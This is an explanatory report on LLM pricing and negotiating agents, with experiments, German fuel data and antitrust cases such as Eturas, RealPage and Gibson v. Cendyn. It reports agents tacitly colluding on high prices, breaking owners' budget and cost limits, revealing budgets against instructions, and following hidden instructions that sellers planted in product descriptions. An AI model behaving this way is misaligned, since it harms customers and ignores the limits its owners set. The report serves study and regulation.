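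Customers may lose from this division of the market, even though it can look like harmless specialisation because each good ends up with its lowest-cost producer. Suppose a good sells for \$100 minus \$1 for every unit the two firms produce, and it costs one firm \$40 per unit and the other \$50. If they compete, the lower-cost firm makes 23.3 units, the other makes 13.3, and the price is \$63.30. If the higher-cost firm withdraws, the other makes 30 units and the price rises to \$70. The withdrawing firm gives up a profit of \$178 on this good, but if the roles are reversed for a second good, it gains \$356 there, so both firms come out ahead. With a large enough cost difference, the higher-cost firm would leave even under competition, so market division suggests collusion only when a competing firm would have stayed.

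Fish and colleagues also tested agents as bidders instead of sellers. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same amount to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Under competition, both would bid the full value and earn nothing. Again, the agents' earnings depended on one line of the prompt. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per round, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that higher bids win more often. Two bidders who always bid zero would earn 50% each, so even the first group was far from full collusion. Fish and colleagues ran this auction only 12 times per prompt.

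### Markets of mixed models

Nearly all of these experiments put identical agents against each other, but real competitors may buy their pricing agents from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Jun Yeong Lee put four firms in the standard market. With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The firms used four models: Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek's model. Lee chose each provider's cheapest version and kept its reasoning to a minimum. The agents saw the last 20 periods, could not communicate, and did not know how demand worked.

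A market could include one model, two models with two firms using each, or all four models, which gave eleven types of market. Lee ran each type 20 times for 200 periods and measured the results over the last 50. In the table, "near monopoly" means a profit gain of at least 0.6, "near competitive" means a profit gain of at most 0.15 at ordinary prices, and "overpriced" means prices more than 0.30 above the monopoly price. The remaining runs ended between these categories or with prices below cost.

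| Models in the market | Profit gain | Average price | Runs near monopoly | Runs near competitive | Runs overpriced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
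| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 3 | 10 | 0 |

When all firms used the same model, the results depended heavily on which model it was. Claude firms usually settled on a common price within 10 to 15 periods. DeepSeek firms often undercut each other by a cent at a time until prices were near the competitive level. GPT firms never settled on a price. Their plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other firms' prices, and in most runs prices drifted far above the monopoly level. In those runs, the firms earned little and customers were worse off than under a monopoly.

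Four of the Gemini runs are hard to describe as collusion. Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00, and in these runs the price stayed there. At that price, each firm earns 3.4 per 100 potential customers, less than half the competitive profit of 8.2. Any one of them could have earned about 54 by cutting its price to 1.80, yet the agents wrongly described the situation as a stable equilibrium that no firm had an incentive to leave. DeepSeek agents also misdescribed their market, writing of tacit collusion even when their prices were close to competitive.

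Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were mixed mattered more. The profit gain was 0.24 with DeepSeek alone, 0.73 with DeepSeek and Gemini, and 0.33 with DeepSeek and Claude. Lee attributes this to the models' opening prices. Gemini starts at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both lower their prices for about the first 30 periods, then mostly hold them steady. A market with Gemini therefore tends to settle at a higher price.

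The comparisons between individual mixes are less certain than the table suggests. None of the seven mixing effects remains significant on Lee's main statistical test after correcting for the number of comparisons. The drop in the four-model market has the best support, because it was nearly the same in both batches of runs and is significant on a second test after the same correction.

The firm that kept prices high did not gain the most. In markets with Gemini and DeepSeek, DeepSeek firms charged six cents less on average (1.79 against 1.85), which was enough to give them a profit gain of 0.87, against 0.59 for the Gemini firms. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order when all four models compete, but in the paper's own figures Claude is slightly ahead of DeepSeek there. Lee points out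 that a regulator who looks for the firm that raised the price may find the colluder that profited least.

Gemini mostly didn't respond to DeepSeek's lower prices. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini firm, that firm lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time. Claude firms did so 18% of the time. High prices in these markets seem to result more from inertia than from threats, which again falls short of the strict definition of collusion.

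Inertia also leaves these agents open to exploitation. If three firms hold the monopoly price of 2.05 and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, the fourth firm's profit rises from 20 to 34 per 100 potential customers, and the others' profits drop to 8 each. Lee's followers usually undercut by only a few cents, but a rival that cut further could have earned much more. Critics found the same weakness in Q-learning.

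### Experiments that found competitive prices

Bichler and colleagues tested an LLM against better-adapted rivals in a harsher market, where products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. One opponent was a learning program that could use the LLM's visible prices to calculate what it would have earned at every other price. The program priced slightly below the LLM's high price and earned 71% of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the LLM stopped charging its high price, and both sellers' prices fell.

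An LLM can also be attractive to a firm without keeping prices high. Bichler and colleagues gave another agent only a summary of its own results and let it change its pricing plan every 25 periods. In ten runs against each of four kinds of slower-learning programs, it took 71 to 72% of the profit, mostly by undercutting them. Customers kept 72 to 84% of the total gains from trade.

When copies of this agent competed with each other, prices fell close to the competitive level and customers kept 95% of the gains. Agents that set a new price every period and saw the full history of both firms' prices left customers only 15% of the gains when they competed with each other in the same market.

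To find the cause, Bichler and colleagues returned to the standard market and changed one feature at a time, running each version five times. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the agent chose probabilities for many prices instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the gap between the agents' prices and the competitive price. All the changes together, including less frequent updates, reduced that gap to 13% of the difference between the monopoly and competitive prices. This fits the theory that a firm needs to see its rival's price to respond to a cut.

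Regulators may not be able to keep prices competitive simply by hiding rivals' prices from pricing agents. In one run, an agent that could not see its rival's price competed with an agent that could. The better-informed agent kept returning to a high price, and the other learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. The average price stayed well above the competitive level, and the agent with less information collected 71% of the profit near the end of the run. Single runs like this one can't establish how typical such results are.

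*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* looked for other conditions that lower prices, using the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. It first tested whether the agents could find the monopoly and competitive prices in a one-period market, and they came within 5% of both. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level when the agents competed over many periods.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
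|---|---|
| Two short-sighted LLM agents | about 0% |
| Two patient LLM agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted LLM agent | 10% |
| Two LLM agents with unequal access to data | 7% |
| A patient LLM agent and a Q-learning program that no longer learns | 2% |
| A patient LLM agent and a Q-learning program that still learns | 8% |
| Three patient LLM agents | 36% |
| Four patient LLM agents | 11% |
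| Five patient LLM agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller LLM, both patient | 21% |

Short-sighted agents competed in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, whereas a preference for earlier profit made no difference in Fish's experiment. The results probably differ because the agents in the first paper had to maximise profit over horizons of different lengths, which is a much clearer instruction than to prefer money sooner.

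Three firms have more room to raise prices than two, which makes the jump to 36% with three sellers less surprising. In the standard market, the monopoly price is 31% above the competitive price with two firms and 46% above it with three. The fall to 3% with five sellers fits the textbook view that large groups find it harder to collude. But the number of sellers is not a dependable safeguard. Four Claude firms in Lee's experiment reached 79% of the extra monopoly profit, and four agents in a single run by Bichler and colleagues all stayed at the highest price allowed.

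The paper's conclusion that pairing an LLM with Q-learning disrupts collusion entirely also needs some care. It rests partly on the fact that the two never settled into sustained coordination within 1,000 periods. But when the Q-learning program was still learning, customers paid 8% more than under competition. That is slightly more than they paid when two LLM agents had unequal data, which the paper rates as a medium level of collusion.

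### From artificial markets to real ones

In these experiments, LLM agents can reach high prices without being told to collude and without exchanging messages. Separate groups have found this with several models. Experimenters can also identify causes, such as a line in the prompt or access to a rival's prices, by rerunning a market with a single feature changed.

Real markets differ from these experiments in ways that could push prices in either direction. In most of the experiments, agents have equal and constant costs and see every price immediately, which should make collusion easier, but they usually can't contact each other, which should make it harder. A real owner might also notice that a price of 3.00 had driven away nearly every customer, and lower it.

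Even a perfectly realistic simulation would not show how common collusion is in real markets. In Lee's experiment, 99 of the 220 runs (45%) ended near the monopoly profit and 46 near the competitive profit. The 45% depends on the experiment's design, which gave each of the eleven types of market 20 runs. The same results would imply a share of 95% if every real market had two Gemini firms and two Claude firms, and 15% if every market had one firm per model.

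A real estimate would require knowing which models firms use, how they instruct them and which data they supply. Firms have reasons to keep this private. Fish and colleagues quote a prominent law firm that advises clients to disclose nothing publicly about their pricing algorithms, because regulators or plaintiffs could treat the disclosure as communication with competitors.

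## Experiments in which agents bargain over discounts

If the headphone shop lists a pair at $100, every customer pays the same price, and competitors can see it and respond. When the shop's agent negotiates a discount with one customer, the terms depend partly on how well that customer's agent bargains, and only the two sides know them.

Private terms make tacit collusion harder, because a rival can't punish a price cut that it doesn't notice. A shop that cuts its price only in private conversations could go undetected for a long time, although a rival that loses sales might eventually suspect something.

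But private terms also remove a protection for weak buyers. When careful customers force a shop to lower its list price, careless ones benefit too, a benefit they lose when each customer bargains separately.

### Strong and weak negotiators

*The Automated but Risky Game* had LLM agents bargain over 100 products. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had a budget, which ranged from below that cost to above the list price.

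To estimate what a weak agent costs its owner, the researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three older or smaller models as weak ones. They compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing of models.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount off the list price | Average payment compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | same |
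| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |

Weak sellers lost much more than weak buyers, probably because the list price limits what a buyer can lose. Two strong agents settled about 6% below the list price, so a buyer who got no discount would overpay by only about 6.5%. The price can fall much further before it reaches the seller's cost. The table also understates sellers' losses because it shows revenue, not profit. If goods cost the seller 80% of the usual price, a 14% drop in revenue eliminates about 70% of the profit.

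These percentages may not carry over to headphones. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so very expensive items dominate the averages.

Some agents also broke their owners' limits. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. Its rate of below-cost sales rose to almost 18.5% when the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost and the right outcome was no deal. Stronger negotiators weren't always better at keeping to their limits. OpenAI's o3, one of the stronger negotiators, overspent in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

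Buyers with large budgets sometimes paid more than the list price. This often began when the seller asked about the budget early in the conversation. Many buyers revealed it, despite instructions not to unless strictly necessary, and the seller then moved its offer towards that figure. Generous budgets also made buyers less persistent. The average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points across budget levels.

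Most of these models are now old, but the gaps may persist as models improve, because each side's result depends on how its agent compares with the other's. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models got better deals as both buyers and sellers. *AgenticPay* (2026), a later benchmark, also found substantial gaps between models, as well as systematic differences between the buyer and seller roles.

### Project Deal

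Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents in trades of people's own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each participant had a $100 budget and a Claude agent that posted offers on the company's Slack, haggled and closed deals without consulting the participant.

Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. The participants exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus versions, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

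People in the mixed markets were assigned Opus or Haiku at random, so the model itself probably caused most of the difference in results. Opus users completed about two more deals than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

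Some of this advantage may come from the opening offer. Opus first asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and settled for $35.

Anthropic estimates that if both sides of a deal switched from Haiku to Opus, the price would rise by only 23 cents, because the buyer's and seller's advantages nearly cancel. Most of the money a better agent earns on a deal therefore comes from the person on the other side, and the advantage disappears once that person has an equally good agent.

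Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model on the price of a given item, so much of it may be because the two groups bought different items. Anthropic acknowledges that even the same-item estimates may be too high, because Opus agents may have found better trading opportunities.

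Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. They also ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which models had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. The ranking is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, because with so few participants, a 17–11 split is compatible both with no preference and with three quarters of people preferring Opus.

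In Anthropic's study, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or at what price, after accounting for the higher asking prices of aggressive sellers. Participants chose their own instructions, so this part of the study was not a controlled test of prompts. By contrast, the prompt's wording had a large effect on prices in Fish and colleagues' experiments.

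The participants were volunteers from one company trading with coworkers, and some asked their agents to be nice. Strangers with more at stake might bargain harder. Ordinary online shopping also involves less haggling because most online purchases have fixed prices, according to the trade publication Practical Ecommerce. For these purchases, a shopping agent's main task is to pick the right offer.

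### Agents that choose the wrong offer

In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a shopping agent that chooses among six products with fixed prices. The platform decides how to rank the products, which ones get a badge such as "Top Pick", and whether to show a decoy, an inferior option that makes another product look better. Each seller decides how much to pay for a better position and how aggressively to tailor its product description to AI readers. The platform and the sellers learn separately by Q-learning, each to maximise its own profit.

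The shopping agent in this simulation is a formula, not an LLM. It gives each product a score,

$$U_i = 0.15\,q_i - 0.30\,p_i + B_i$$

where $q_i$ is the product's quality, $p_i$ is its price and $B_i$ is the sum of the agent's biases. A place in the top three adds 0.90 to the score, first place adds another 0.40, and a badge adds 1.20. Tailored descriptions add more, especially in prominent positions. The agent then chooses by the same logit rule as the customers in the two-firm market, so a higher score makes a product more likely to win.

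Affonso measures harm as the loss of consumer surplus, defined here as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. The best product has a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, which gives a surplus of 0.41. The worst gives −0.12, so a customer who receives it has paid more than it is worth. The averages over 100 runs were:

| Who adapts | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | none |
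| Sellers only | 0.333 | 9.6% gain |
| Platform only | 0.222 | 27.0% loss |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | 37.1% loss |

When both sides adapted, customers lost more than twice the 17.4% that the separate effects add up to. Affonso's explanation is that good sellers earn more per sale and can spend more on their descriptions, so tailored descriptions draw the agent towards better products while the platform ranks by quality. But once payments decide the ranking, poor sellers can buy the positions where tailoring works best.

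The comparison behind the "more than twice" claim is doubtful. In the simulation, the platform earns money only from the winning seller's payment for position, and those payments are fixed at zero when the platform adapts alone. By the paper's formulas, the platform then earns nothing whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. The 27.0% loss looks more like the effect of arbitrary rankings and badges than of learned exploitation. The 37.1% loss is unaffected, but there is no sound figure to compare it with.

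The 37.1% depends on how little weight the agent gives to quality and price. Without the bias term, the agent would pick the best product 17% of the time and the worst 16%, barely better than chance. Customers would get an average surplus of about 0.14, less than the 0.191 they get from the exploited agent. The agent does well in the fair market because the platform ranks the best product first, and the agent's biases pull it towards whatever is ranked first. So the simulation mainly shows what happens when a platform misleads an agent that can hardly judge products for itself.

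Affonso based the position effects largely on ACES, a benchmark in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of a product list 77% of the time. That figure is evidence that position matters a great deal, but it doesn't establish that quality and price matter as little as the simulation assumes. When the weight on quality was tripled, the extra loss from joint adaptation fell from 19.7 to 10.6 percentage points. The extra loss almost disappeared when the simulation used an unbiased agent.

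*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested real LLMs in a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, where customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, talk to the businesses' agents and pay for an offer. The stronger models showed much less position bias. When three identical businesses differed only in their position in the search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. ACES had found strong position effects in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the bias probably depends on how a marketplace presents its offers.

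All the models, however, were biased toward the first proposal they received. They accepted it 60 to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. This does no harm when the offers are equally good, but Bansal and colleagues warn that it could lead businesses to compete on speed instead of price or quality.

This could raise prices. Suppose, for example, that two shops sell headphones that cost them $60 a pair, and customers' agents will pay up to $120. The agents take the first offer 80% of the time and otherwise choose the cheaper one. Each shop answers first half the time, so even at $120 it sells to at least 40 of every 100 customers and earns $2,400. At any price below $100, it would earn less, even if it also won all 20 customers whose agents compare offers. So neither shop will charge less than $100, although competition would push the price towards $60 if every agent compared offers.

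Adding more sellers may not help such customers. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses and often picked worse ones.

Some sellers in these tests cheated by inventing awards and reviews, or by hiding instructions in their descriptions that told shopping agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the cheating business.

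### Collusion, exploitation or incompetence

None of these experiments demonstrates collusion by the strict definition. Affonso's "vertical tacit collusion" comes closest in name, but no threat of punishment keeps the platform and sellers cooperating. Affonso notes that neither side is tempted to defect. Exploitation by the platform is a better description, because the platform gains while the sellers' profits fall.

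Posting fake reviews, hiding instructions and raising the price after a buyer reveals its budget are exploitation too. Project Deal shows a milder form, in which one agent bargains better than the other without necessarily doing anything improper. Posted prices or giving both sides equally good agents would protect the weaker side.

An agent that buys over budget or sells below cost is merely incompetent, because it breaks its owner's limit whatever the other side intends. A simple program that rejects such deals would stop both. Taking the first offer also starts as incompetence, but sellers can exploit it once they learn that answering quickly lets them charge more.

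It is still unclear whether secret discounts would break up collusion between sellers. An experiment to test this would have to let rival sellers bargain privately with the same customers over many rounds, then compare their prices with those in a market where every discount is public.

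## Deployed pricing systems and court cases

German petrol stations work in conditions close to those of the experiments. Since August 2013, they have had to report price changes to a federal office in real time, according to a 2021 draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark and colleagues. Websites, phone apps and car navigation systems then show drivers the new prices. The government introduced the rule because it worried about tacit collusion and high prices. But the rule also lets a station's software see a rival's price cut almost immediately, and in theory fast detection makes high prices easier to sustain.

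### Petrol stations in Germany

According to trade publications, AI pricing software became widely available to these stations in 2017. In the published version of their study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) measure its effect on margins, the difference between a station's retail price and the wholesale price. Adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software.

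Stations don't disclose when they start using such software, so the economists inferred it from four habits: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it responded to changes in the crude oil price and local weather. For each habit, they looked for the week that best separated old behaviour from new. A station counted as an adopter if the weeks for at least two habits fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, according to a summary of the accepted article by Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's four authors.

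Some stations will have met the test by chance or because of a new manager. But such cases should be spread over the whole period, whereas most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software became available.

Stations that adopt may also differ from the rest in ways that affect margins. To account for this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology for all its stations, and that decision should have little to do with conditions at any one of them. Clark and Ershov report that, with this method, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did. The 2021 draft, which used a slightly different test for adoption, puts the price increase in two-station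 markets at 4 cents per litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank.

The method could mistake some other change by the brand for an effect of the software. For instance, headquarters might have taken over pricing from station managers at the same time. But such a change alone should also have raised margins at stations that had no competitors or whose competitor had not adopted the software, and the study found no such rise.

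A shared supplier is harder to rule out. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems, but Assad and colleagues could not observe which program any station used. If two neighbouring stations used the same program, the supplier might have pooled their data, or the program might have given both the same advice, as in Cao and Hu's model. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of petrol-pricing software, partly to find this out.

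The stations' behaviour offers some evidence of collusion in the strict sense. Where all stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. Part of this result follows from the method, since a faster response to competitors was one of the four signs used to identify adoption. The method does not explain the difference between cuts and increases, which looks like punishment but also like ordinary price matching, which a programmer could have written into the software from the start.

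Assad and colleagues argue that the programs learned this behaviour because, in the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software. But even a station that changed its price ten times a day would make only 3,650 changes in a year, far fewer than some of Bichler and colleagues' trial-and-error programs needed. Either the German programs learned much more efficiently, which is possible because Clark and Ershov say that such software first trains on past data, or the delay has another cause.

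Evidence from other markets is thinner. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites Brown and MacKay (2023), who found that faster pricing technology raises prices for all sellers even when only some have it. In Germany, by contrast, prices rose only when all sellers adopted pricing technology. The paper also cites Musolff (2022), who found repricing patterns among Amazon sellers that are consistent with tacit collusion.

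### Parallel prices and agreements

Even if the German programs learned to keep prices high, the station owners probably broke no law. Clark and Ershov write that a firm that decides on its own to adopt pricing software does not violate competition law in most countries. They also know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand in their study.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A headphone shop that sees a rival charging $100 and matches it is acting alone, even if both owners know that a price war would hurt them. If the owners agree by phone to charge $100, both break the law. Customers pay the same price in either case, so parallel prices alone are not enough to prove an agreement, and courts look for evidence of contact or commitment between the firms.

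EU and UK law also prohibit "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. The CMA may also be able to use a market investigation to remedy coordination between firms, including tacit collusion, without having to establish whether they reached any understanding.

Some economists would prefer to regulate the pricing rule itself. When humans collude, the rule for punishing a price cut exists only in their heads. Clark and Ershov point out that a program's rule is in its code, so an authority could identify the rules that favour collusion and require firms to avoid them. This would be harder with LLM agents, because no line of code determines how they respond to a price cut. The authority would have to infer an agent's rule by testing it, and a small change in the prompt could alter that rule.

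### Eturas and the 3% discount cap

In one important European case on shared software, Lithuanian travel agencies used an online booking system called E-TURAS to sell trips on their own websites. The system's administrator emailed agencies to ask whether it would be appropriate to lower their online discounts, as the law firm De Bandt recounts in *The Court of Justice sheds light on the finding of concerted practices*. The administrator then announced, through the system's internal messages, that it would limit discounts to between 0% and 3%. It also changed the booking software so that agencies could not enter a larger discount, according to another law firm, Willkie (2016).

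In 2012 Lithuania's Competition Council fined Eturas and about 30 agencies a total of €1.5 million, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2016). Siakka and Carloni, two competition lawyers, note that the Council's finding didn't rely on evidence that the agencies had met or written to each other, and that the initiative came from the administrator. Some agencies protested that they had never received or read the notice.

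The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case in January 2016. It held that if an agency knew of the message, a court may presume that the agency took part in a concerted practice. The agency can rebut this by showing that it publicly distanced itself from the cap or reported it to the authorities, or by offering other evidence, such as a record of systematically giving discounts above the cap. This last option implies that agencies still had some way around the software's limit.

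Knowing about the limit and staying silent could therefore be enough to establish collusion, even if no agency had promised anything to another. An agency that read the notice knew that its competitors used the same system and faced the same limit, so it could stop offering 10% off without much fear of losing customers to one that still did.

The CJEU treated agencies that didn't know of the message differently, and left the Lithuanian judges to decide which agencies had known. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017) reports that Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to the facts later in 2016.

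By itself, the cap was an ordinary business rule. A headphone shop may decide on its own that its discount agent can never take more than 3% off. The same limit becomes dangerous when the shop's software supplier announces it to every competing shop and the owners carry on without objecting. A referee agent shared by several competitors could become a hub in the same way.

### RealPage and confidential rents

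In Eturas the supplier imposed a limit openly. The case against RealPage, a Texas company whose software gives landlords daily rent recommendations, was mainly about the data used to produce them. Renters and others had filed more than 20 lawsuits by 2023, and the US Department of Justice sued in 2024.

The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage bars the company's software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents and ends practices that aligned prices among competing landlords, according to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). The government had also objected to features that limited rent decreases and to meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information, National Mortgage Professional reported in *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

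Confidential data matter because landlords often cut prices in private. Suppose two landlords advertise a flat at $2,000 a month, but one gives new tenants the first month free. Over a year, those tenants pay an average of $1,833 a month, and a competitor who reads only the advertisements doesn't notice. If both landlords send their actual leases to the same software, its recommendations can take the discount into account even if neither landlord sees the other's leases. Keeping a discount private may then no longer prevent a competitor from responding to it.

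RealPage and the government announced a settlement in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing. According to ProPublica, it agreed to stop collecting nonpublic information through market surveys. A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026. According to the legal news service MLex (2026), RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' nonpublic, sensitive information to calculate rents, and the company may no longer train its models on data from active leases.

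These terms restrict what the software can learn about competitors, but they don't stop competing landlords from using the same software. The training rule, as MLex describes it, also allows data from leases that have ended. Two landlords could still receive similar recommendations because both use the same model. Jo and colleagues' theory suggests that such correlation can hurt customers even if competitors share no secrets. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) describes a filing in which the government maintained, despite criticism, that the settlement fully resolves the problem.

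Landlords settled too. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. That is less than $9 per unit. The judge also issued a final consent judgment against the landlord LivCor, according to Mealey's (2026). These cases ended without a trial, so they don't establish whether the software raised rents, or by how much.

### The Las Vegas hotels

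In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued several Las Vegas hotel companies and Cendyn, which supplied them all with the same revenue-management software. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, the guests claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to buy the software and follow its recommendations. They also claimed that, even without such an agreement, the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn together raised room prices.

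A federal court in Nevada dismissed both claims, and the guests dropped the first one on appeal. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected the second in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). The court held that the guests' allegation that competing hotels had independently bought licences for pricing software was not enough to state a claim under Section 1. It was the first US appeals court to rule on the question.

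The Ninth Circuit wrote at the start of its opinion that competing hotels would "undoubtedly" violate the law if they agreed among themselves to follow a third party's price recommendations, but it treated separate decisions to buy the same product as lawful. To win such a case, a guest therefore needs evidence of an agreement among the hotels, such as messages in which they promise to follow the software's recommendations.

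This gives little protection against high prices that arise without any promise. The American Antitrust Institute, which favours stronger enforcement, asked the court to reconsider. It argued that the decision would exempt the shared use of pricing software from antitrust scrutiny, even though experts agree that such use can raise prices and facilitate collusion. It says courts should at least weigh how contracts for such software affect competition, even if the hotels never agreed with each other.

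The Justice Department had also taken a broader view than the court. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), the US antitrust agencies hold that competitors can break the law by using a common algorithm for recommended or starting prices, even if they then charge different final prices. The agencies also hold that competitors can break the law without a direct agreement with each other if a supplier invites them to act together and they accept, for example by signing up for its software. The department put these arguments to the Ninth Circuit, but the hotels won.

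### Rules in force in 2026

California has since made such cases easier to bring. Its Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", a method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to recommend or influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke explains. It also prohibits coercing others to adopt the prices that such an algorithm recommends. The law applies even if the competitor data are public (Alston & Bird, 2025).

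An LLM that two headphone shops use to set prices could fit this definition if it looks up competitors' prices online. Using it would not by itself be illegal, because the ban applies only if there is also a conspiracy or coercion. But according to the California Legislature's analysis, a complaint now needs only to make a conspiracy plausible, and plaintiffs don't have to allege facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. A firm therefore has good reason to find out who else uses its pricing software and what data go into it, and to keep records of how it sets prices.

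New York has gone further for housing. A law that took effect in December 2025 made it the first state to ban algorithms that set residential rents, according to the trade publication Multifamily Dive. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents* that the ban applies only to software that "performs a coordinating function".

A landlord can be liable for acting knowingly or with reckless disregard, so using a program without asking how it works is risky. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) advises landlords to understand a program's data, algorithm and output, and to check that it uses only data from their own properties. RealPage has challenged the law in federal court as a violation of free speech. The case was still open when JD Supra, a legal publisher, reported that the next briefs were due on 27 February 2026.

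The UK's regulator, the CMA, has said the most about AI agents. In March 2026 it stated that a firm is responsible for an AI agent's conduct just as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. According to the law firm Bristows, the CMA expects firms to understand how the system works, set clear boundaries, monitor its output and intervene quickly if it risks distorting competition. Bristows considers discounts among the riskiest decisions for an agent to make or recommend.

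This principle may answer a question that Eturas leaves open, which is whether a shop has been told about a discount cap if the supplier's notice reaches only the shop's AI agent. An owner who is responsible for the agent as for an employee would find it hard to claim not to have known.

The CMA also warns that a traditional audit may not be enough for LLMs. It suggests testing how an agent responds to different wordings of its prompt and adding explicit instructions against collusion. Fish and colleagues' two prompts show why the wording needs testing. Such a test has to examine the prices an agent sets rather than its answers to questions about collusion.

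Firms that break UK competition law face fines of up to 10% of their annual turnover, and the CMA offers up to £250,000 to anyone who reports a cartel. The CMA is investigating Hilton, IHG, Marriott and the data company CoStar over suspected sharing of sensitive information through CoStar's hotel analytics tool. When Osborne Clarke described the case, the CMA had not decided whether the evidence was strong enough to bring formal objections.

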